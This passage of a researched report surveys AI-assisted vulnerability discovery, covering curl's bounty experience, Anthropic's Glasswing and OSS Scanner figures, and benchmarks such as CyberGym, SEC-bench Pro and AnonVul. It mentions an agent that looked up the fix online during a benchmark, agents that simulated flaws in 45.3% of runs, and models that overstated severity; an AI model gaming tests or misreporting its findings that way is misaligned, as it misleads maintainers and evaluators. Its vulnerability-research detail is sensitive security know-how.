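
| Problem with the report | Example | What a reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | The report quotes a function that the program has never contained | The source code |
| Overlooked check | A function in another file already limits `count` to 1,000 | The code that calls `read_records` |
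| Unreachable code | Only an old test program calls `read_records` | How developers build and use the program |
| No security effect | On some systems `malloc(0)` returns a null pointer, so the function rejects a valid empty list | What an attacker could gain |
| Outside the security boundary | The documentation allows only trusted machines to send records | The project's security policy |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the same multiplication last week, or the newest version already fixes it | Earlier reports and fixes |
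| Exaggerated severity | The report claims that an attacker could run code, but the overflow can only crash the program | How a real attack would work |

A reviewer who counts every real bug as a correct report will calculate a much higher precision than one who counts only new vulnerabilities. The usefulness of a correct report also depends on who reads it. Chainguard, which supplies maintained versions of open-source software, has collected more than 40,000 findings from AI models. It wrote in *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) that a large share of them affect only old versions, because models scan the software that companies actually run. People who can't upgrade may need those reports, but they are useless to the maintainers, who fixed the flaws long ago.

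### Curl's bounty and the worthless reports

Curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that of the 477 reports received in the first five and a half years, 73 described vulnerabilities, 92 described bugs with no effect on security, and 311 described neither. The team could usually dismiss the worst reports within minutes, but Stenberg warned that a long and plausible report could take much longer to disprove, whether a person or an AI had written it.

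Such reports became common in 2025. By July about a fifth of that year's submissions were what Stenberg called AI slop, and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the seven-person security team read each report, for anything from 30 minutes to three hours. Even if only three people read each report for half an hour, the team spends 30 person-hours reading 20 reports to find one genuine vulnerability. Some of curl's maintainers had about three hours a week for the project.

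Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg wrote that the bounty had cost over $100,000 and brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and that he hoped ending it would remove the incentive to report invented ones. According to figures from HackerOne, reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous year, while other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen little change or a slight fall.

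### Better reports, and more of them

The worthless reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Ending the bounty may have helped, but models also improved at about the same time, so curl's figures can't separate the two causes. In the autumn, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. They were typically accurate, though far too long, and often came with a working proof of concept.

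Over about a year, engineers at AISLE, the company that found the twelve OpenSSL flaws, worked with AI tools to find 35 curl flaws that received CVEs, more than any other group or person ever had. Stenberg gave part of the credit to the skilled people who backed up the tool's findings.

Anthropic's Mythos model did less well at first. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that its scan of curl had found one vulnerability. The scan's other four findings were three false positives and a bug with no security effect, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Five findings are too few to measure precision. The scan also seems to have missed many flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a later release of curl fixed 18 flaws that a community effort found after the Mythos scan, including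 one that was 25 years old.

In September an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner reported a use-after-free in curl's handling of uploads. The curl team confirmed it within hours and rated it high severity. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, although an attacker would find it very hard to do more than crash the program.

Most reports were about much smaller problems. Many depended on strange combinations of curl's options that no real application was likely to use. The team could not ignore them, because the CVE Program has an appeals process, and someone else could assign a CVE if the team refused. On 26 October 2026 the team began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help assess them. This lets attackers read about these flaws a little earlier, which Stenberg accepted because the team was close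 to its limit.

### Forty-five reports in one morning

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service that sends a model's reports to maintainers without human review. Curl joined the service at the end of October and on 5 November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with scripts or inputs to reproduce them.

The maintainers confirmed five of the reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last report was wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

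Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the team might have accepted some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The reports took considerable work however they were classified. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Stenberg wrote that curl might leave the service if the findings stayed this trivial.

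### Project Glasswing's findings

Curl is one of more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic has scanned with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to May 2026. "Serious" here means high or critical severity.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Reviewed by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
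| Judged real, out of those 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Judged both real and serious, out of those 1,752 | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six outside security firms did most of the reviewing, and Anthropic did the rest. A reviewer reproduced the problem, rated its severity again, checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a report for the maintainers.

Reviewers lowered the severity rating of 493 real findings, 28% of those they examined. The model overstated severity about three times as often as it reported something false. In April, contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases, so that small sample made the ratings look more accurate than they were.

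Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate is sound only if the unreviewed findings are as likely to be serious flaws as the reviewed ones. It also leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model had rated medium or low.

By then, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects but knew of only 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). It had sent most of the reports unreviewed, at the maintainers' request. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

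### VulnCheck's reading of the ledger

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry is little more than a hash at first, and Anthropic adds the project and type of flaw only when the period for keeping the flaw private ends. In September 2026, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims.

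The ledger then had 2,736 entries. Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates, and the rest were still open. Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. This objection is weak, because the number of fixes depends on how quickly maintainers work. The withdrawn entries made up 9% of the ledger, which is consistent with the claimed rate.

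Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings (51.3 divided by 91.5), and with that many only if Claude rated as serious every finding that they did. The security firms had agreed with 69% of Claude's serious ratings after excluding false findings.

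Maintainers may be stricter because they know how people use their software. But the samples also differ. The firms reviewed findings that Claude had already rated serious, while Garrity could use only findings that a maintainer had rated and Anthropic had published. Garrity did not report how many findings met both conditions.

The 90.6% and 91.4% are instead the shares of findings that an outside firm thought were real. Anthropic (2026) explains on its public dashboard that this true-positive rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they lie outside the project's security boundary. The firms give their verdicts before the maintainers have seen the report. By a similar standard, about 91% of the 45 curl reports would have counted as true positives.

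### The figures in November

The next table compares Anthropic's figures at the end of August, which Garrity used, with those of 2 November.

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 4,576 (91.4%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
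| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Marked withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |

The rise to 94.2% is poor evidence that the model became more accurate. The number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368, but the number judged real rose by 1,433. New reviews alone can't produce that result, so Anthropic or its reviewers must have reversed at least 65 earlier verdicts or changed how they counted.

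Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that maintainers had fixed only 217 flaws. That figure comes from the ledger and is almost certainly too low, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same day. The ledger may lag because Anthropic waits before revealing the details of a patched flaw, though Garrity had already pointed out in September that the two counts didn't match. Even with 629 patches, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVEs it could attribute to Anthropic.

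Duplicates made up more than a fifth of the ledger in November. VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait for review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) cautions that the counts are not directly comparable because the two August entries were labeled "merged". VulnCheck's explanation is still probably part of the reason, because Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them, and Anthropic has since seen more cases of several people finding the same flaw.

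Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers get before the company publishes a flaw. From January 2027, they will have 30 days for a serious flaw and 45 for any other, instead of 90. The new limits don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, and plans to send a patch or workaround with each report when it can.

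Human reviewers can't keep up at the present rate. Between August and November, Anthropic's models produced nearly nine new candidate vulnerabilities for each one that people reviewed. OSS Scanner avoids this delay by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

### How much each check helps

Vulnerable code is rare, so most reports from even a fairly accurate detector are false unless something checks them. The most effective automatic check is to require a proof of concept and run it under a sanitizer. ReproCue reproduced some of the Linux bugs reported by Google's Sashiko, and maintainers confirmed 69% of those, compared with 9.3% in a sample of Sashiko's emails. Part of that difference came from selection.

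A crash in the real program shows that the reported code exists and that no overlooked check blocks the input. If the input arrives the way an attacker's would, the crash also shows that the code is reachable. Some of HarnessAgent's false crashes came from inputs that no real caller would supply. A crash does not show whether a bug is new, how serious it is or whether the project treats it as a security problem. The reports that curl received in November came with proofs of concept, but 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities.

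A second agent can look for a missed check or an unrealistic attack. In GitHub's search of 40 programs, the second run was right about four times in five that a problem existed, but people kept only 19 of the 91 findings it let through. A second agent can also share the first one's mistaken idea of what a program should do, especially if both use the same model.

Human reviewers corrected more of the severity ratings in Glasswing, but Anthropic notes that its outside firms may also have classified some findings wrongly. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Garrity thinks the model's own ratings would improve if a specialist in severity wrote its instructions.

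All these checks work best for memory errors, which are mistakes regardless of the program's purpose. For a logic error, the proof of concept shows only what the program did, and someone still has to know what it should have done. This is one reason Bajaj and colleagues still had many false positives in web applications after running a proof of concept for every report.

Sanitizers would also miss most of the flaws that curl now fixes. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg estimated that using a memory-safe language, which prevents errors such as buffer overflows, would have avoided only 14 of them. For most of the other 67, a maintainer had to decide how curl should have behaved.

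## Benchmarks, comparisons with other methods, and flaws still missed

Curl's maintainers could judge the 45 reports they received, but they couldn't know how many flaws the model had missed or whether another tool would have found more. To measure this, researchers collect known flaws into benchmarks and count how many an agent can find. In PrimeVul, a model only had to label each function. Most newer benchmarks require a proof of concept that the researchers can run.

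### Triggering a flaw from a description

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 memory errors that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects. An agent receives the code from just before the fix and a short description of the flaw. For `read_records`, the description might be "the function doesn't check the number of records before it computes the size of a buffer." The agent can run the program on an input and revise that input. The agent succeeds if the input crashes the old version under a sanitizer but doesn't crash the fixed version.

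The best CyberGym score that Wang and colleagues reported was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. According to Ben Asher and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly every task by late 2025, so the benchmark no longer separates the strongest models.

CyberGym gives models a description of each flaw, which removes much of the search, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can find flaws by itself. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. The benchmark also can't show whether agents find flaws that fuzzers miss, because a fuzzer found every flaw in it.

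### Searching without a description

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, gave agents no description of the flaws. Their benchmark has 920 flaws from 139 OSS-Fuzz projects. An agent has 90 minutes and $10 to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent triggered any flaw, and the share in which its patch also stopped the original proof of concept. The researchers ran Opus 4.5 on an earlier set of 615 tasks.

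| Model | Triggered any flaw | Found and patched the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 triggered a flaw in two thirds of the tasks, but usually not the intended one. The projects contain other flaws, and finding one of those is also a success. The $10 cost limit explains most of the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because Opus 4.6 costs much more per token and reached the limit sooner.

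*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 344 flaws in harder targets, namely the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines of Chrome (V8) and Firefox (SpiderMonkey). The prompt gives partial hints, naming the source files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of crash to expect. The agent has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer.

| Model | V8, out of 103 | SpiderMonkey, out of 104 | Linux, out of 137 | All, out of 344 | Ran out of time |
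|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 201 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 134 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 106 | 208 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 30 |

GPT-5.5's total is 58.4%. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on most tasks, but among the runs that finished, it had the highest success rate on all three targets. That comparison favors Opus 4.6 because agents tend to finish easy tasks sooner.

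Some other benchmarks are much smaller. BountyBench has 40 tasks built by hand from flaws that earned bug bounties, and in one version of each task, the agent isn't told what the flaw is. In ZeroDayBench, agents have to find and patch 22 new critical flaws, according to *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026). With 22 flaws, one lucky find raises a score by 4.5 percentage points.

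Models had room to improve on all of these benchmarks except CyberGym when the benchmarks' developers published scores, but newer models have since come out. Outside researchers can't always test these newer models. Lee, Liu and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because safeguards blocked the newer Claude models they had access to. On the AnonVul benchmark, safeguards stopped all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has used SEC-bench Pro to test its own newer models, including GPT-5.6.

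### Deciding whether a crash counts

CyberGym's rule of comparing the old and fixed versions can reject a correct answer. Suppose the developers of `read_records` fix it by limiting the number of records, but the same message then causes a second overflow in a neighbouring function. An agent that submitted this message would fail the test because the message crashes both versions, even though it triggers the described flaw.

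SEC-bench Pro also runs each input on a third version, the latest release. A language model then reads the crash reports and decides whether the crash matches the intended flaw. Lee, Liu and colleagues checked the model's decisions by hand and counted 464 correct solutions across the six agents they tested. CyberGym's rule would have rejected 204 of them, including 56 of GPT-5.5's 106 on Linux. Counting every crash as a success would have credited Opus 4.6 with 42 flaws in V8, although it triggered only 23 of the intended ones. The language model's decisions had 99.1% precision and 97.2% recall.

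Benchmarks sometimes reject answers that are real discoveries. In CyberGym, 759 inputs crashed the fixed versions of programs. Wang and colleagues investigated these and found nine previously unknown flaws and 18 incomplete fixes. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found an unknown flaw, not on the benchmark's list of answers, in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. A score based on a fixed list can therefore understate what an agent found.

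### Answers that a model may remember

A model can also solve a benchmark task from memory if its training data is contaminated, meaning that it includes the CVE entry, the security advisory, the fix or the developers' discussion of it.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it replaced CyberGym with a harder test built from old Firefox CVEs. Each CVE had taken people considerable effort to find, and Opus 4.6 reproduced more of them than Ben Asher and colleagues expected. They didn't know how far to trust the result, so they turned to the current version of Firefox.

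An agent with internet access can look up an answer instead of remembering it. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, agents could search the web, and one opened the change that had fixed the flaw it was supposed to find. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs, compared with 106 offline. The difference is not all due to internet access, because the early runs also accepted inputs that worked only with administrator rights.

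One remedy is to test models on flaws published after their training data ends. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older CyberGym tasks and 5.6% of the newer ones, while three other models did about equally well on both. On CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% on older flaws and 13.0% on newer ones, while Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on both. None of these differences was statistically significant, and both teams concluded that memorization had little effect. However, GPT-4.1 was tested on only 142 newer flaws and solved eight, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The remedy is also temporary, because the next model's training data may include the same flaws.

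Planted flaws, like those in DARPA's contest, are new to every model and let researchers measure recall, but they are somewhat less realistic than natural ones. They also stop being new once the organizers publish them.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, altered real programs instead. Their benchmark, AnonVul, has 132 recent flaws in applications' business logic, such as the rules for who may see or change what. They removed product names, version numbers and recognizable web addresses from both the source code and the running program, then replayed a proof of concept to check that each flaw was still there.

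Restoring the programs' names in 20 of the tasks raised the success rate from 21.25% to 40.83%. On Copyparty, a file server, it rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. Memory of published flaws probably explains only part of this rise, because a name also lets the model draw on what it learned about the program's ordinary features. A human tester would know those features too, so searching an anonymous program is harder than a real search. The names also misled some agents. Kimi K2.6 recognized Gitea, a site for sharing code, and spent its time on unrelated old flaws.

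Searching current software for zero-days avoids memorized answers without altering the program. Wang and colleagues ran agents on 431 current projects, where GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found seven, four of which GPT-5 also found. But nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed. Researchers also can't repeat such a test fairly on later models, because maintainers fix the flaws and the reports become public.

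In *MobileCybench*, Ho, Boneh and colleagues (2026) made such searches more repeatable by writing 495 automatic checks, called probes, for 13 Android apps. Each probe tests a security rule rather than a known flaw. For example, a probe could check that one app can't read another app's private messages. It would detect any flaw that breaks this rule, including one that nobody knew about when the researchers wrote the probe. Building and running the benchmark exposed 23 new flaws, and maintainers have confirmed most of them. However, writing hundreds of rules takes a lot of work, and the probes miss any flaw that breaks none of them.

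### Agents compared with fuzzers

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and found that researchers often test agents in ways that make the results impossible to compare. Testing different methods on the same programs is more informative, though the methods rarely have equal budgets.

The planted flaws in DARPA's final show how much the contest systems' findings overlapped with those of an ordinary fuzzer given up to six hours per harness.

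| Found by | Planted flaws, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Both the fuzzer and at least one contest system | 32 |
| Contest systems only | 22 |
| The fuzzer only | 2 |
| Neither | 7 |

The contest systems had much more computing power and also ran fuzzers, so this comparison tests what other methods add to fuzzing. Fuzzers and agents also found only some of the same flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

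In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) fuzzed 11 programs for 72 hours each, by which time coverage was growing very little. They then gave five models, running as agents, the fuzzer's inputs and a list of branches that no input had reached. Each model spent 12 hours on each program. Together, the models found 13 confirmed bugs in six of the programs and none in the other five, which included OpenSSL and libxml2.

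Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven of the 13 bugs, and the older Qwen3.7-Max found none. At least eight of the bugs were found by only one model, so running several models was worthwhile. However, the researchers also counted bugs that an ordinary fuzzer can't recognize because they don't cause a crash. They did not report what the fuzzer would have found in another 12 hours, so the result doesn't show that agents were a better use of that time.

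### Agents compared with static analyzers and people

In the earlier comparison on known flaws, Codex and Claude Code found several times as many flaws as CodeQL, partly because CodeQL lacked information about each project's own functions. In Semgrep's own test, its combination of fixed rules and a model beat general agents on authorization flaws. Agents and analyzers can also be used together, because an agent can use an analyzer's results.

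Two agents can also solve more tasks together than either does alone. On SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 solved 46 of the SEC-bench Pro tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 29. They had only 20 in common, so together they solved 55. On Linux, GPT-5.5 solved almost everything that Opus 4.6 did, so adding the second agent helped little.

The evidence comparing models with human analysts is much weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that Forescout, a security company, used commercial models and an open-source agent framework to find four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, which runs login pages for public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's analysts had missed one of these flaws when they examined the same code by hand. This comparison is direct but covers only one flaw, and the article doesn't give the time the analysts spent on the code.

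XBOW's first place on HackerOne's leaderboard is also hard to interpret, because an automated system can test many websites at once and so collect more points than a person without being better at testing any one site. A fairer comparison would give experts and agents the same unfamiliar program and the same number of hours, then count the flaws that each found alone.

### How AI-found flaws differ from others

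Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026 and compares flaws that AI had probably found with other published flaws. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the study's main figures.

| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
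| Rated low risk by Google | 39% | 69% |
| Rated medium risk | 58% | 28% |

About 3% of the flaws in each group were rated above medium risk, so the AI-found flaws were more serious on average only because fewer of them were low-risk. Google reserves its high-risk rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and with a direct effect, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

Google's researchers thought the difference largely reflected where people point their agents, since research programs often have them examine infrastructure and important security barriers. It may therefore have little to do with what AI is good at finding. CVE records also have no standard way to credit AI, so the second group probably contains many flaws that AI found. Cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE, so those flaws appear in neither group.

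VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. That matched the rate for all flaws published in the same period, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

With only fourteen cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. Attackers also had less time to exploit many of the AI-found flaws before VulnCheck's count, because the largest search programs began only in April and May.

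Google found a much lower rate of exploitation, 0.23% of all flaws published in 2026. The two companies' rates are not comparable, because VulnCheck counts far more flaws as exploited. It listed 495 in six months, while Google counted 141 in eight. Both studies still suggest that attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws, whoever finds them. But some attacks come quickly. After an agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication.

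### Races and long sequences of steps

Most race conditions are easy to suspect but hard to confirm. In 2026 agents found races in Windows services and in Linux's bonding driver by recognizing which functions share data. During the tests for SEC-bench Pro, an agent also found a related flaw in which V8 checked a value and then used it after it could have changed, and Google fixed it.

Confirming a race requires making the steps happen in the right order, which may take many attempts. Even syzbot often has no input that reproduces a race. So an agent that fails to cause a crash can't conclude that the race is harmless.

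Flaws that need a long sequence of steps are usually easier to confirm, since the program often crashes at the end, but that point is hard to reach. To trigger some flaws in a JavaScript engine, a script has to run a function until the engine compiles a faster version based on assumptions about the data, and then break one of those assumptions. GPT-5.5 solved 77% of the Linux tasks in SEC-bench Pro but fewer than half of the tasks in either JavaScript engine. Lee, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to how directly an input can reach the flaw. A program can make the kernel calls it needs in a chosen order, but a script influences the engine's internal state only indirectly.

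SWE-Test measured this difficulty more closely. Shi, Lin and colleagues gave agents 60 branches that a fuzzer had reached late in its run and asked them to find an input that would take each one. There are no published answers for a model to remember, but the task doesn't test whether an agent notices a flaw. The table gives averages for seven models using Claude Code. "Feedback" means an agent could check how close its input came to the branch.

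| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right function | 62.6% | 75.2% |
| Took the right branch | 19.3% | 36.4% |

The agents usually reached the function but often failed to work out the exact values the branch required. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, took the right branch in 55.0% of the tasks with feedback. A concolic engine or a short script could help find these values, as they do in fuzzing.

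Models can find some of these flaws. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD's TCP code, and the flaws found in Anthropic's later work on Chrome included memory corruption in the browser's JavaScript engine. Neither result shows how many similar flaws the models missed.

### Interactions between components

A flaw can exist only because two components that each look correct are built on different assumptions. One service might accept a user's name without checking it because another service was supposed to. An agent that reads each service separately finds nothing wrong. Agents mostly missed such flaws in the tests on recently robbed smart contracts. Still, OpenAI's models used flaws in two companies' systems when they broke into Hugging Face.

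Confirming such a flaw may require a working copy of every component, with the right versions and settings. *ReproBench* (2026) tests whether an agent given only a CVE number can find the affected software, set it up and reproduce the flaw. The tested models succeeded in 5.3% of model–CVE pairs.

In 45.3% of the runs, the agent simulated the flaw instead. For `read_records`, the agent could write a new program with the same multiplication and make it crash. That crash would not show that the original program was vulnerable, since a check elsewhere in the original might limit the count. Reviewers therefore need to check that an agent's proof of concept ran against the real software.

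### Authorization and business logic

Authorization flaws are often hard both to find and to confirm. One AnonVul task comes from Graylog, a program for managing logs. A user could create an access token, a kind of password for programs, but only for their own account. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

```java
User owner = users.load(requestedOwner);
if (!mayCreateToken(caller, caller))      // should check the owner
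    throw new ForbiddenException();
return tokens.create(owner);
```

The code checks whether the caller may create a token for themselves, then creates one for whichever user the caller named. An ordinary user could get a token with an administrator's powers. The server's reply looks exactly like the reply to a permitted request, so AnonVul's check compares the caller with the token's owner and reports a flaw only if they differ and the token is real.

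Claude Opus 4.8 did best on AnonVul, with 23.11% of attempts successful. The six agents in the main test together solved 63 of the 132 tasks. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. Access to the source code raised the average success rate from 11.11% to 18.06%.

Agents still failed most of the remaining tasks when given more time and money. Yang, Xu and colleagues chose ten tasks that every agent had failed, added two newer models, and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Eight of 160 planned attempts succeeded, though safeguards blocked 21. Five of the eight successes took no more than the original 20 minutes and $5, so a newer model or another try may have helped more than the higher limits.

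In about 35% of the failed attempts in the main test, the agent never identified the rule the application was supposed to enforce. On Gitea, for example, someone with read-only access to a project could obtain an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in the running program but did not infer that the release was meant to be private. Those defects earned no credit because the benchmark counts only the intended flaw.

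Another 14% of failures came from misjudging the results. MiniMax M2.5 took a reply as proof of success because its status code was 200, which normally means that a request worked. However, the page displayed "401 Unauthorized". Agents also lost track of their tests. One deleted a login key as its owner before trying to delete it as another user, so the key was already gone.

Even so, agents have found such flaws outside benchmarks, as they did in Outline and WooCommerce. The Next Web reports that a criminal group used AI to find one in 2026, a hard-coded exception that contradicted a program's own login rules. Google's researchers discovered the group's plan for a mass attack and worked with the software's maker before the group could carry it out.

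### Cryptographic errors and closed hardware

A program can misuse cryptography without crashing or producing output that looks unusual. Two of the flaws AISLE found in OpenSSL were of this kind, and both are easy to confirm once someone suspects them. For example, a tester can check the command that signed only the first part of a large file by changing a byte near the end and seeing whether the old signature still passes.

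Other cryptographic errors are harder to confirm. For example, a program may reveal a secret key through tiny differences in its running time, which a tester can detect only with many careful measurements on a particular processor. CyberGym includes flaws in cryptographic libraries, but only those that a sanitizer can detect. Wang and colleagues left cryptographic weaknesses for future work, so CyberGym's scores don't measure how well agents find them.

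The main obstacle with closed hardware is access. Agents can examine firmware after decompiling it, and Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview found flaws in phone firmware. Confirming a flaw may still require the device itself. If the manufacturer encrypts the firmware, the agent may not be able to read it.

Finding flaws in a finished chip is even harder, because its circuits are not available as text. A tester can send it inputs and measure its outputs, timing or power use, but those measurements may not reveal which circuit is at fault. Tests on chip designs are poor evidence of what agents could find in a finished chip, because the design code is readable and the organizers have often planted the flaws.

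## What a search costs, and how researchers and developers use it

Benchmarks usually limit how long an agent may work on each flaw. In a real search, people can run the agent as often as they can afford, so a low success rate matters less if each run is cheap. If one run finds a flaw with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

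In Heelan's first experiment, o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 8 of 100 runs, so *p* was about 0.08. At that rate, 10 runs have a 57% chance of finding the flaw and 28 runs have a 90% chance. When Heelan gave the model more code, the rate fell to 1 in 100, so a 90% chance would take about 230 runs.

Repeated runs bring diminishing returns because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a program has three flaws, and a single run finds them with probabilities of 8%, 1% and 0.1%. On average, 28 runs find 1.2 of the three and 280 runs find 2.2, so spending ten times as much finds about one more flaw. If the model can't recognize a flaw at all, more runs don't help, though a different model might.

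### The price of the successful run

The run that found the OpenBSD crash cost under $50, according to Carlini and colleagues, and the whole search of about 1,000 runs cost under $20,000. They caution that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the $20,000 did not pay for this flaw alone. If there were 40 findings in total, each cost under $500 on average, not counting the cost of checking them. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

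One success in 1,000 runs suggests that *p* was 0.1% and that a 90% chance of finding the flaw would take about 2,300 runs. But one success is too few for a good estimate, and the runs differed because the scaffold assigned agents to different files. An agent that started in the TCP code probably had a much better chance than one that started in a disk driver, so much of the money was spent searching code that didn't contain the flaw.

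Prices have also fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125, so a search that used the same number of tokens would cost about a third as much at list prices.

### IronCurtain

Niels Provos, who added the flawed TCP code to OpenBSD in 1998, later built an open-source scaffold called IronCurtain. In an article published by APNIC, Provos describes using it to look for that flaw and for new ones. One agent, the orchestrator, decides which specialized agent should work next. It reads only a journal of what the other agents have tried and found, not the program's code. Each agent starts afresh and reads what it needs from saved files, so a long investigation doesn't have to fit into the amount of text a model can handle at once.

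An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD flaw by reading the code, but couldn't start OpenBSD in its container to test the flaw. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 by hand until it had written a fuzzer for the one function and crashed OpenBSD in a virtual machine.

The new findings are better evidence than the OpenBSD result, because Provos already knew about that flaw. Provos reports previously unknown vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. Opus 4.6 found one in a media framework, with some human help on the final test. GLM 5.1, a Z.AI model that anyone can download, found an 18-year-old flaw in how a library calculates a memory request. Provos withheld the projects' names while maintainers worked on fixes, so outsiders could not yet check these results.

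One investigation of a medium-sized program used about 10 million tokens and cost $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1 used 27 million tokens on average, but its tokens were cheaper, so the total cost was close to Sonnet's. A smaller Qwen model couldn't run the workflow. Provos does not say how many investigations found nothing, so the cost per flaw can't be calculated from these figures.

### Cheap models and hints

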